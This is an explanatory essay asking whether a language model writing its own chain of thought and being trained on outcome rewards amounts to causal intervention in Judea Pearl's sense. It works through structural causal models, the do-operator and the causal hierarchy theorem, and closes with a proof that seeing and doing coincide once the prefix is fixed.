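# Does a language model's chain of thought count as causal intervention?

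## What do "seeing", "doing" and "chain of thought" mean?

Large language models are computer programs that produce text one piece at a time. Many newer ones write out a long chain of thought, or reasoning, before they answer, and their developers train them by rewarding correct answers. The term "causal intervention" comes from the mathematics of cause and effect that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. Intervening on something means setting its value from outside, rather than only observing the value it happened to take. Critics, including Pearl, hold that a model trained on text has only observed. But a model that writes its own reasoning and then gets a reward for the result seems to be doing something more.

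### How a language model learns and writes

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units that are generally smaller than a word and larger than a character. A typical vocabulary holds about 100,000 tokens, according to *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026). The prefix is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far. The model uses the prefix to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Given the prefix "The barometer fell, and by evening there was a", a good model puts much of its probability on "storm", some on "gale" and almost none on "sandwich".

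The model gets these probabilities from pretraining. Developers collect a corpus of text, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues put at 1 to 20 trillion tokens for current models, and run the network over it. At each position they look at the probability the network gave to the token that really came next, and they adjust the weights, the numbers inside the network, so as to raise it. The quantity they minimise is

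loss = − Σ log p(next token | prefix),

summed over every position in the corpus. A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the loss; a token that it gave one chance in a hundred adds 4.6.

During pretraining, the prefix always comes from the corpus and is never built from the network's own predictions. If the network assigns a higher probability to "gale" where the author wrote "storm", the next prediction still starts from "storm". The probability assigned to "gale" affects only the size of the correction to the network.

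During generation, unlike pretraining, the weights stay fixed. The program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again on the longer prefix. A low temperature setting concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Some programs always take the most likely token instead, which is the procedure *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses to introduce the subject. Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe pretraining and generation as complementary uses of the same probability model. That is mathematically correct, but it leaves out where the prefix came from. The model reads tokens somebody else wrote during pretraining, whereas during generation it wrote many of them itself.

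A chain of thought is this kind of generation applied to a problem. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the term for a connected series of intermediate steps that ends in the final answer. At the time, the method was to put a few worked examples in the prompt, so that the most likely continuation was another worked solution. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 16% to 47%, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Researchers soon found that simply telling the model to think step by step could produce the same behaviour.

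The extra text helps because each written step becomes part of the input to everything after it. Suppose a train has 9 carriages with 48 seats each, 57 seats are empty in total, and a model is asked how many passengers are sitting. If the model must answer at once, it has to get to 375 in the computation for a single token, but if it first writes "9 × 48 = 432", it has the 432 in its prefix when it does the subtraction. A harder problem can have more written steps.

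### One round of training on the final answer

Prompting brings out reasoning the pretrained model can already imitate, while outcome-reward training changes the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives the clearest public account of this training. It describes a first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained this way directly after pretraining.

Each round begins with a prompt that puts a question, such as one from a mathematics competition, inside a template. The template asks for the reasoning first and then the answer, each between its own tags. DeepSeek sampled 16 outputs from the model for each question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, and doubled the length limit late in training. Because sampling is random, the 16 outputs contain different reasoning and may reach different answers. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes each output as a pair (c, a), where c is the chain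 of thought and a is the answer.

The next step checks a, but not the contents of c. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with the answer key. For a programming problem, it runs the submitted code against prepared tests. In the simplest version, which *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. DeepSeek added a reward for putting the reasoning between the proper tags.

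Last, the training program changes the weights to make outputs that scored above the average of their group of 16 more probable and those that scored below it less probable. The change applies to the reasoning as well as the answer, although the reward for being right depended only on the answer. The updated model then gets new questions.

Over 10,400 such steps, DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students. Its outputs also grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own work more often, though nobody had supplied demonstrations of how to reason at this stage. (Pretraining had of course supplied a great deal of human reasoning already.)

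In practice, models are rarely trained with outcome rewards alone. DeepSeek began training its later model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand examples of readable reasoning. It also gave a small reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, which rewards the reasoning rather than the outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls checking an answer by plain comparison with a stored value brittle, since a correct solution in an unexpected format can fail the check, and a long proof has no short answer to compare.

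But unlike in pretraining, a token the model chooses stays in the text, affects what the model writes afterwards, and can determine whether the model gets a reward. This looks a lot like trying something and seeing what happens.

### Pearl's three levels

Whether a chain of thought counts as intervention in the technical sense depends on Pearl's classification of causal questions, often called the ladder of causation. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note from his university, explains it with shopping. Sales records can show how much more likely customers who buy toothpaste are to buy floss. This is association, or seeing, written P(y | x), the probability of y among cases where x occurred. Asking what would happen to sales if the shop doubled its price is a question about intervention, or doing, written P(y | do(x)). The old records are not enough to answer it, because customers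 may behave differently under a new price. Counterfactual questions, Pearl's level of imagining, ask how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a headache that went away after someone took an aspirin would have gone away without it.

Pearl needs a description of what produces the data to say exactly how these questions differ. A causal graph is a rough description of this kind. It has a dot for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. The standard example is the barometer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* traces to Richard Jeffrey in 1969. When air pressure drops, the barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. The graph has arrows from pressure to the barometer reading and from pressure to the storm, but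 none between the reading and the storm.

A structural causal model fills in the arrows with equations. In the definition that Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, give, it consists of background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables of interest, one function for each variable of interest, and a probability distribution over the background. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and its own background term, which stands for everything the model leaves out and which people usually call noise. For the barometer:

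pressure ← U₁

reading ← f(pressure, U₂)

storm ← g(pressure, U₃)

The arrows here replace equals signs to show that, in a structural model, the right-hand side produces the left. An algebraic equation can be read in either direction, and Pearl complained in Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* that science therefore had no way to write that the weather moves the barometer but not the reverse.

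In the simplest models, such as those in *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022), the noise terms are independent of one another. Bareinboim and colleagues also allow two variables to share a background term, which represents an unmeasured common cause.

### What the do-operator changes

Seeing leaves the equations unchanged. To find P(storm | reading is low), an observer takes the days on which the barometer reading happened to be low and calculates the fraction that had storms. Doing, written do(reading = low), replaces the equation for the reading with "reading ← low" and leaves every other equation as it was. On the graph, this removes the arrow from pressure to the reading.

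Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Let pressure be low on 30% of days. Let the barometer read low on 90% of the low-pressure days and, through faults, on 10% of the others. Let storms follow on 80% of low-pressure days and 10% of the rest. Then storms come on 31% of all days, and on about 66% of the days when the barometer reads low, so the reading is a useful forecast. Now someone pushes the needle down and holds it there every day. The equation for storms never mentions the needle, so storms still come on 31% of days:

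P(storm | reading = low) ≈ 0.66, but P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.31.

Pressure here is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables correlate even if neither affects the other. Seeing and doing can also differ without a confounder. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine, where the boiler pressure directly determines the gauge reading. Forcing the gauge to zero doesn't change the boiler pressure, because the influence runs from the boiler to the gauge. Seeing and doing agree in some cases. Nothing else in the weather model acts on pressure, so lowering the pressure around the barometer by hand gives the same distribution of readings as waiting for a low-pressure day.

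The difference between seeing and doing is easier to miss in medicine than with a barometer. Bareinboim and colleagues describe an imaginary drug for which seeing alone would mislead us about even the direction of the effect. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if a health official gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. Doctors had mostly prescribed the drug to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only people with a natural resistance to the disease develop in this population. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others, so it looks beneficial in the records because most of the patients who took it were resistant.

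We can use the same model to answer counterfactual questions. For example, it implies that about 2% of the patients who died without taking the drug would have lived had they taken it. No trial could measure that figure directly, because those patients are already dead.

In everyday speech "doing" suggests a person with a purpose, but Pearl's definition doesn't require one, and acting with a purpose isn't enough to meet it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who checks the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer's dial to match. The dial still predicts storms because its position still depends on the pressure, through the experimenter. Setting the dial independently of the pressure, for example with a randomising device, would break that link. Experimenters assign treatments at random for the same reason, so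 that who gets treated doesn't depend on the doctor's judgement or on anything that influenced it.

### The question in two parts

Bareinboim and colleagues include a table that matches the first two levels to kinds of machine learning. It puts supervised and unsupervised learning, which include pretraining, under seeing, and reinforcement learning under doing. Outcome-reward training is reinforcement learning, so it falls under doing in this table. That doesn't settle the question, because the do-operator applies to a particular variable in a particular system, and the name of a training method specifies neither. Bareinboim and colleagues have in mind an agent who reaches into the system from outside, as the hand does to move the needle.

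A reasoning token doesn't fit that picture well. Unlike the tokens in the corpus, no author supplied it. The model computed its probability from the prefix and sampled it at random, and the same network then reads it as input. The correct answer was also fixed before the model wrote anything. So is writing a reasoning token doing or seeing, and if it is doing, what does it intervene on?

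## What is the objection that language models only watch?

Pearl put the objection in its strongest form in 2018, when he told Quanta Magazine that deep learning was stuck at the level of associations. However skilfully anyone manipulated the data, he said, the result was still "curve fitting". In a paper that year, he listed seven tasks that he considered impossible for any system that learns only associations (Pearl, 2018).

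The objection contains three claims when applied to language models, and answering one may not answer the others. Suppose a model has read the records of a million patients, and a hospital then lets it prescribe.

- The data claim is that observations alone do not settle what would happen under action. The same records may be compatible with a drug that helps and with a drug that does nothing.
- The own-output claim is that a model trained to predict other people's text mistakes its own outputs for evidence. In the records, a prescription is a clue to what the doctor noticed about the patient. The model may go on treating it as a clue after writing the prescription itself.
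- The experimentation claim is that a learner that has never acted will not know how to find causes by acting. Even if the hospital offered to run a trial, the model would not know which trial to ask for.

### Why records leave the effects of action open

The causal hierarchy theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues call it, supports the data claim. It shows that for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of the observations still leaves some questions about intervention unanswered. "Almost every" means that if we drew a causal model at random from any smooth distribution over such models, the chance of drawing an exception would be zero. For the step from observation to intervention, there are in fact no exceptions, because for any causal model we can build a second one that produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention.

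Their smallest example involves a treatment, recovery and two hidden coin tosses for each patient. In the first world, one coin determines who gets the treatment and the other determines who recovers, so the treatment does nothing. In the second world, patients get the treatment only if their two coins match. Any patient whose first coin lands heads recovers. The treatment would also make patients recover if their coins landed tails and then heads, but those patients never get it because their coins don't match.

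In both worlds, hospital records show a quarter of the patients in each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery. But if a health official treated everyone, half the patients would recover in the first world and three quarters in the second.

More records would not help, because the records would be the same in both worlds. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that a reasoner who can represent only one level cannot reach the next with any amount of data or computing time. This matters for chain of thought, since the most obvious thing it gives a model is more computation.

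The theorem, though, guarantees only that some question about intervention stays open, not that all of them do. It also applies to a learner who brings no causal assumptions, and a modest assumption can be enough to settle a question. Another of their examples works like a yes-or-no message passing between three clerks, A, B and C, with B in the middle. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and each clerk who copies the message gets it wrong one time in ten. If the message started with A, changing A's note to "yes" would make C's note a "yes" 82% of the time. If it started with C, changing A's note would do nothing, and C's note would be a "yes" half the time. Someone with a pile of all three clerks' notes can't tell the two cases apart from the notes alone, but can if they also know which clerk wrote first.

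So a learner can infer the effects of actions from observations if it also has the right causal assumptions. Language models learn from text, which includes causal assumptions that people have written down.

### What changes when the records are text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, call this a loophole in the theorem. One learner might take measurements in many cities and mountain ranges and work out that altitude affects temperature. Another might read it on Wikipedia. Both learn the same causal fact, but only the first inferred it from measurements.

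They make the idea precise with a "meta" causal model, in which facts about interventions in another causal model count as ordinary observations. Their example is a real correlation of 0.79 between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per head. The likely explanation is that wealth increases both. In their simplified version, half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate have many laureates, but if every country had to eat a lot of chocolate, only a quarter of all countries would have many. Someone with only a table of chocolate consumption and laureates couldn't work out the second figure, but someone who had also read that wealth affects both and that chocolate has no effect on prizes could.

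Zečević and colleagues do not think the loophole makes language models causal. They conjecture that a model answers a causal question correctly only when the relevant fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss. They call such a model a causal parrot, which would repeat a false causal statement as readily as a true one. They could not prove the conjecture, because that would require finding the relevant causal facts in the training data and showing that repeating them minimised the loss, which they consider infeasible or nearly so.

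Zečević and colleagues tested chain of thought themselves, but they acknowledge that the results were inconclusive. They asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, 20 questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" It got 45% right, and all of them right when the prompt included worked examples. But it may only have been mirroring the reasoning in those examples. Another model, Luminous, reached 75% with such examples, the same score it would have got by answering "yes" every time. Zečević and colleagues wanted a test in which nobody supplied the reasoning, and they assumed that this would rule out chain of thought. Such a test no longer rules it out, because models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero write their own reasoning without worked examples in the prompt.

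Pearl accepted the loophole in September 2023, in the statisticians' magazine Amstat News. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether AI programs were still on the first level of the ladder. Pearl replied that the ladder's restrictions "do not hold anymore", because the data is text, which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He had tested ChatGPT on a puzzle about a firing squad in which two soldiers shoot on a signal and either shot would kill. He asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first soldier had held his fire. After some prompting, ChatGPT explained correctly that the second soldier's shot would still have killed him.

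Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He expected that a problem with the same structure but a different subject, such as inoculation, would need prompting from scratch. (He was somewhat more generous to reinforcement learning, because it trains machines on interventions.)

In a later interview, The Peterman Post's *Turing Award Winner*, Pearl said that language models do not violate the restrictions of the ladder, because they read accounts of the world that people have already interpreted. This is in substance what he had told Mackenzie, although it sounds like the opposite. The theorem still holds, but it applies to learners who have only first-level data, and a large collection of human writing contains more than that.

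Pearl made the point again in a January 2026 podcast episode, *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism* (Harris, 2026). Harris asked why more data and computing power would not be enough. Pearl answered that language models summarise world models written by people and do not discover them from data. For example, he said, they get doctors' interpretations of what happened in the hospital. Harris asked whether developers could also put in the hospital data, and Pearl replied that the limits of the ladder of causation would then apply.

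Summarising is a fair description of what a model does when it repeats causal facts. It fits less well if the model can work out causal facts that its training text does not contain. Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025) tested this on a small scale in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*. They start by distinguishing how a learner receives data from how the data was produced, a difference that the word "watching" hides. A learner can passively receive a record of somebody's interventions, as when a reader of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* watches Alice drink from a bottle to see what it does.

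They built 59,049 small causal models, each with four numerical variables, and described them in an invented language. Each data string contained the name of a causal model, any interventions on that model, and one noisy set of resulting values. Each inference string contained a counterfactual question about a causal model and the correct answer. They trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to predict the next token of these strings. For 1,000 randomly chosen causal models, the training data included data strings but no inference strings.

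The network then answered counterfactual questions about those 1,000 causal models with an average error of 0.016. The smallest difference its number tokens could express was 0.1, and always guessing the average answer gave an error of 2.237. The network did about as well on the causal models for which it had seen inference strings.

Each data string contained between zero and two interventions, so the network was trained on the results of experiments on all 1,000 causal models. It therefore climbed the ladder from doing to counterfactuals, rather than from seeing to doing. The theorem also leaves that step open in general, but the narrow setting made it possible here. Every causal model was linear, the variables came in a fixed order, and each weight was −1, 0 or 1. The network could also learn how counterfactual inference works from the other 58,049 causal models.

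But this network was not a parrot, because its answers were nowhere in its training text. Butkus and Kriegeskorte also looked for causal models inside it. They trained simple decoders to read the ten weights of a causal model from the network's internal activity. This worked almost perfectly for one weight. For the other nine, the best decoders were right between about 50% and 77% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. In one example, they altered the activity until the decoder read a weight as 1 instead of 0, and the network's answers changed to those the altered causal model would give. If having a causal model means having an internal structure that works like this, a small network trained only on prediction had one. That doesn't tell us whether ChatGPT had one in 2023, but it does mean that being trained on prediction doesn't prove it lacked one.

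Researchers disagree about how well prediction works outside such a setting. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) sets out conditions under which a transformer trained to predict can identify causal structure. Arpit (2026), in *CausalNTP*, finds that standard next-token training does not teach transformers to rely only on causally relevant earlier tokens, regardless of model size or amount of data. But Arpit's remedy is to change the training algorithm rather than let the model act, so the failure counts against the usual way of training on text more than against learning from text.

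The part of the data claim that still holds is narrower than what Pearl said in 2018. Some causal questions have answers that follow from the training text, even if nobody wrote them down. A chain of thought can answer these by finding the relevant assumptions and results and combining them correctly. Other questions can't be answered from the text, however well the model reasons about it. They require new information about the system in question, such as a drug, and the model can't get that information just by writing about the system.

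### When the model reads its own words

The own-output claim would stand even if the training text contained the answer to every causal question, because it concerns what the model does with text it wrote itself. An imaginary drug described by Bareinboim and colleagues shows the danger. Of the patients who took it, 74% survived, because most of them had high blood pressure and were resistant. If the records include the prescription and the outcome but leave out the blood pressure, a model trained on them learns that "survived" is the likely continuation after "prescribed the drug". This is correct for the doctors' prescriptions, because the doctors had examined the patients.

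If the model writes "prescribed the drug" for every patient without knowing anyone's blood pressure, only 25% of them would survive. But the network computes its next prediction from the prefix, which contains the same words whoever wrote them, so it again predicts 74% survival. More training on the same records would not correct this, because 74% is the right prediction for what comes next in the doctors' files. There is also a formal proof that predictors trained on other people's actions can mislead themselves in this way.

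The same mistake is possible in a chain of thought about arithmetic. In human writing, "so the answer must be 12" usually comes from somebody who has worked it out. A model might write the sentence as a guess and then treat it as evidence that the answer had been worked out.

To answer the own-output claim, training would have to make the model treat a token it chose differently from the same token in someone else's text, at least where the difference matters. Pretraining offers no opportunity to learn this, because the prefix always comes from the corpus. Outcome-reward training does, because the model continues from its own tokens and tends to lose the reward if it relies on a bad guess.

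### Learning by trying things

The experimentation claim draws most on the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who studies how young children learn about causes. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this research as showing that children form causal hypotheses and test them by intervening on their surroundings. Gopnik argues that choosing what to try is a large part of how children learn.

Gopnik drew the contrast with AI in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* (2023), written with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. They describe language models as cultural technologies that, like writing or libraries, are very good at passing on what people already know. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* illustrates the supposed limit with a world in which only birds can fly. According to the article, a language model in that world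 would never come up with an aeroplane.

Their evidence included a task about unusual tools, in which participants had to choose a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle. People associate the ruler with drawing, but the teapot has a round base. According to Psyche's *New experiments show that very young children are better at solving creative puzzles*, 85% of children and 95% of adults chose the teapot, while the five AI models ranged from about 8% to 76%. These models date from 2023, so the figures don't show what current models can do. The task is also a weak test of the experimentation claim, because choosing a teapot from a list doesn't require trying anything out.

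Gopnik's *Empowerment as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment* gives a more useful account of why children explore, connecting it to an idea from reinforcement learning. Programmers can reward an agent for empowerment, which means control over outcomes, whether or not those outcomes are useful. The usual measure is the mutual information between actions and outcomes, or how much we learn about the outcome by knowing the action. If a baby shakes a rattle half the time, and it makes a noise exactly when the baby shakes it, the mutual information is one bit. If a mobile moves only with the draught from the window, the mutual information between the baby's movements and the mobile's is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore choose the rattle. Shaking it at arbitrary moments works roughly like an experimenter's randomising device, so the pattern the agent finds is likely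 to be causal.

Pearl similarly told Harris that any intelligent system has to explore, like a baby in a crib finding out why one toy makes a noise and another doesn't. In an interview with The Peterman Post, he proposed giving a system raw data on patients, smoking and cancer, letting it run some experiments, and withholding the articles on the internet. He thought that language models would fail this test. But when the interviewer suggested having a fleet of robots experiment at random and feed the results back into a language model, Pearl agreed that this could supply some of what was missing. So at least part of his complaint is about what the model gets to do rather than the kind of network it is.

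The experimentation claim has a gap, because a model might learn how to experiment by reading about it. People write about their experiments, including the ones that failed and what they tried next. Lampinen and colleagues have tested this possibility. Chain of thought would be a different answer, in which the model learns by doing. For that, the model would have to try something, get back a result it could not have written itself, and use that result to choose what to try next. Outcome-reward training does return a result from outside, the reward, but it arrives after the reasoning is over and changes the model's weights without ever appearing in the text the model reads.

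## Is writing a reasoning token an intervention by the formal definition?

Pearl's do-operator replaces an equation, so we can't apply it to a chain of thought until we write down the equations that produce one. Two research groups did this independently in 2024. One wanted to know what a language model would have written if one of its earlier words had been different, and the other wanted to know what it would have written if someone had altered the model itself. We can also use their equations to ask whether a model is intervening or observing when it writes a token.

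### Text generation as a structural causal model

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, break each step of generation into three equations:

probabilities ← network(prefix)

token ← sampler(probabilities, noise)

new prefix ← prefix followed by token

The weights determine the first function, and the second is the program that draws the tokens. Each token gets a fresh noise value, independent of the prompt and of the noise for every other token. This noise is the only source of chance after the prompt, so the prompt and the noise values together determine the entire text.

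The simplest kind of noise is a random number between 0 and 1, which Simmons (2025) uses in *Heads or Tails*. Suppose the prefix is "The barometer fell, and by evening there was a", and the network gives "storm" a probability of 0.6, "gale" 0.3 and all other tokens together 0.1. The sampler can then write "storm" if the number is below 0.6, "gale" if it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and some other token if it is higher. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead draw a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary, add it to the network's score for that token, and take the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the sampler picks each token with exactly the probability the network gave it.

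The choice of recipe matters only for counterfactual questions. Suppose a model chooses between tokens A and B, and the probability of A is 0.6 after one prefix and 0.7 after another. One sampler writes A when its random number is below 0.6 after the first prefix and below 0.7 after the second, so any number that gives A after the first prefix also gives A after the second. Another sampler writes A when the number is below 0.6 after the first prefix and above 0.3 after the second. The probabilities are the same, but 0.2 now gives A after the first prefix and B after the second. Nobody could tell the two samplers apart from their outputs, even by overwriting tokens and letting the model continue. As Ravfogel and colleagues point out, questions about seeing and doing depend only on the probabilities, so for those we can use whichever recipe is simplest.

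### The case against: the model is running its own equation

Chatzi and colleagues give an example of an intervention on a token. A model asked for its favourite colour answers "blue". Someone replaces "blue" with "purple" in the text and lets the model continue from there. This is do(token = purple), because the sampler no longer decides that token and the equations for all the later tokens stay the same.

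When the model writes "blue" itself, the token comes from its ordinary causes, which are the network's probabilities and the noise. Nobody has replaced those causes, so this is an observation rather than an intervention under a literal reading of the definition.

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, which dates from 1994, Pearl (2013) represents an intervention on a variable by giving it an additional cause that works like a switch. When the switch is at "idle", the variable follows its usual equation. When it is at "do(x)", the variable takes the value x regardless of its other causes. The person who pastes in "purple" sets that token's switch to do("purple"), while a model that samples a token leaves the switch at idle. Even after 10,000 tokens of careful reasoning, a sampled token is still an output of the usual equation.

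A defender of the model could reply that Pearl's definition is wider than setting a variable to a constant. In *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, a chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2013) extends the analysis to policies of the form "do x with probability p if you see z". A language model seems to fit this form, since it writes "gale" with probability 0.3 if it sees a certain prefix. Ravfogel and colleagues also allow an intervention to replace the old equation with any new one, including one with its own noise.

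Replacing an equation changes nothing unless the new equation differs from the old one. If a health official tells doctors to treat a random 30% of patients instead of using their judgement, the equation for treatment changes. A model that samples from its own probabilities would be replacing its equation with the same equation. Outcome-reward training does replace the equation, because each update to the weights changes the function that computes the probabilities. But the training program makes that change, and only after the reasoning is over.

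### The case for: the model is outside the system

In control theory and reinforcement learning, the equations for a system usually leave out the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. For example, an engineer designing a thermostat writes equations for how a room warms up when the heater is on. The engineer writes no equation for the heater's switch, because the thermostat will set it. Every setting of the switch is therefore an intervention on the system that the equations describe.

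We can draw the same line around a language model. Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, describe a model that acts in an environment with two equations:

action ← policy(state, noise)

next state ← environment(state, action, noise)

Here the state consists of the current prompt and the model's weights. If we delete the first equation, nothing left in the system determines the action in the second, so the action must come from outside. In that reduced system, a token is an intervention even though the model computed it from the prefix. In a plain chain of thought, the environment only adds each token to the end of the text until the answer goes to the checker.

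Adaptive Agents' *Measure-Theoretic Causality*, a page on the work of the AI researcher Pedro Ortega, applies the idea to an agent that has a model of itself. A robot might have a probability model of its whole life, including its own movements. If it treats those movements like everything else in the model, it is like someone watching a film in which they appear. Ortega argues that for the robot to be an agent, the model has to treat its actions as interventions, even if its internal state fully determines them. This treatment also separates the robot from the world in the model. On this view, whether an action is an intervention depends on how the agent's model treats it, so an engineer could not find out by inspecting the robot's wiring.

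Pearl takes this view of agents deciding what to do. In *Causation and Decision Theory* (Pearl, 2021), he writes an agent's options as do(X = x). He points out that if agents reasoned from P(y | x) instead, patients, for example, would avoid going to the doctor because people who go are more likely to be seriously ill.

### Acts and actions

In his book, Pearl calls behaviour an "act" when we look at it from outside, as the result of the agent's beliefs, dispositions and surroundings. He calls it an "action" when we look at it from inside, as an option the agent is still considering. Observers can predict an act and learn something about the agent from it. An action isn't evidence of anything, because the agent hasn't decided yet, but it becomes an act once the agent carries it out.

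A sampled token fits the description of an act very well, because anyone with the weights and the prefix can calculate its probability. It is harder to say whether a chain of thought contains actions, because ordinary sampling has no separate step that compares candidate tokens by their consequences. The network produces probabilities and the sampler draws from them. Training may have made tokens with good consequences more likely, but habits can form in the same way, and acting from habit doesn't require comparing options.

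The text can contain something closer to an action. For example, a model may write that factoring would take three steps and substitution six, so it will factor. The tokens that state this comparison are still acts, but the two methods are options in Pearl's sense while the model compares them, and P(success | do(factor)) is the right quantity to compare.

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about human choices. Causal decision theorists recommend judging a choice by what it would cause, while evidential decision theorists recommend judging it by what it would be evidence of. In *Conditioning and Intervening*, Glymour and Meek attribute much of the disagreement to the difference between learning that an event occurred and learning that somebody acted to bring it about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes them as saying that the two camps disagree about the causal processes at work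 when a person decides. The causal side thinks that an intervention occurs, and the evidential side thinks that it doesn't.

We can't look inside a person to find out who is right, but we can read a language model's code. In the code, the probabilities depend on the prefix and the weights, and the noise depends on neither. We can't tell from the code whether to count the model as part of the system.

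We can draw that boundary anywhere, but putting the model outside it doesn't guarantee that we can learn about cause and effect from the model's choices. An experimenter who sets a barometer's dial to match the air pressure is also outside the weather system, and the dial still predicts storms without causing them. A language model's choice of token similarly depends on the prefix, so only the sampling noise could let us learn about cause and effect from its choices.

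### How the sampling noise does on Woodward's conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the philosopher James Woodward's account of intervention as four conditions on an intervention I, which changes a variable X to test whether X affects Y. Here, I is the noise for one token, X is the token, and Y is the reward (1 or 0).

- *I must be the only cause of X.* The noise fails this condition as it stands, because the prefix also affects which token comes out. But among runs with the same weights and the same prefix, nothing except the noise can make the token different.
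- *I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.* A drug trial breaks this condition if patients recover because they know they are being treated. The noise meets it. The random number goes into the sampler and nowhere else, and the network later reads the token but never the number.
- *I must not itself result from something that affects Y by another route.* The experimenter who consults the air pressure breaks this one. The noise meets it, because the random number generator doesn't read the problem. It would fail if a programmer calculated the generator's starting value from the text of the question.
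- *I must leave the other causes of Y as they were.* The noise meets this as well. The problem, the answer key and the noise for later tokens are the same whichever number comes up.

Most computers calculate their "random" numbers from a starting value, so the noise values for different tokens do have a common cause. But programmers choose a calculation whose results show no usable pattern, so for practical purposes we can treat the noise values as independent.

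Some good medical trials also fail the first condition. Suppose researchers give a drug to 80% of severely ill patients and 20% of mildly ill ones, choosing the patients within each group by lottery. Severity affects who gets the drug, so comparing all treated patients with all untreated ones would be a mistake. But within each group, treatment depends only on the lottery, so the researchers can compare treated and untreated patients of the same severity. In a chain of thought, the prefix corresponds to severity and the noise to the lottery.

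### With the prefix fixed, seeing and doing agree

We can now prove that the comparison within a group works for tokens. Hold the weights fixed and let h be the prefix. Let U be the noise for the next token, and let V stand for everything else that affects the reward: the noise for all later tokens, the answer key, and any quirks of the checking program. Then

token = f(h, U)

R = r(h, token, V).

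To find the effect of doing, we replace the first equation with "token = y" and leave the second alone:

P(R = 1 | do(y), h) = P(r(h, y, V) = 1 | h).

For seeing, we leave both equations alone and look only at the runs in which the sampler happened to pick y:

P(R = 1 | y, h) = P(r(h, y, V) = 1 | h, f(h, U) = y).

The right-hand sides differ only in the extra condition f(h, U) = y. Once h is fixed, that condition is a fact about U alone. In the barometer example, to learn that the sampler wrote "gale" is to learn that the random number was between 0.6 and 0.9. U is independent of h and V together, so this tells us nothing about V, and we can drop the condition. Therefore

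P(R | do(y), h) = P(R | y, h)

for every token y that has a positive probability after h.

This is a special case of a result in Pearl's 1994 paper. If we know the values of a variable and its direct causes, our predictions are the same whether somebody set the variable or it came about in the usual way. The result requires the noise terms to be independent of one another, which a sampler provides by design. Human writing doesn't, because an author may know things not on the page that affect both the next word and what follows it.

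Another reason the result holds for language models is that the network has no record of whether a person or the sampler chose a token. If one person pastes "gale" after a prefix and another gets "gale" from the sampler after the same prefix, the two new prefixes are identical, and so are the probabilities of everything that comes next.

Suppose a model has copied out a problem and written "We can solve this by". It continues with "factoring" 70% of the time and "substitution" 30% of the time. If we let it finish 1,000 times from this point, about 700 runs use factoring, of which 40% reach the right answer, and about 300 use substitution, of which 60% do. Overall, the model is right 46% of the time. If we pasted in "substitution" every time, we should expect it to be right about 60% of the time. We can predict this without pasting anything because sampling repeatedly from one prefix amounts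 to a randomised trial of the next token. Policy gradients, the family of methods behind outcome-reward training, depend on this.

The trial measures how the token affects this model's success, including through everything the model writes afterward. Substitution may do better only because this model makes more mistakes when it factors. A model with different weights could get the opposite result on the same problem, so the 60% depends on the model as well as the algebra.

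The argument also works for a whole chain of thought c in answer to a question q. The noise values for all the tokens in c are independent of the answer key and of the noise for the final answer, so P(R | do(c), q) = P(R | c, q). But a long chain of thought will almost never come out the same way twice, so we can't estimate its success rate by counting, as we could with "substitution".

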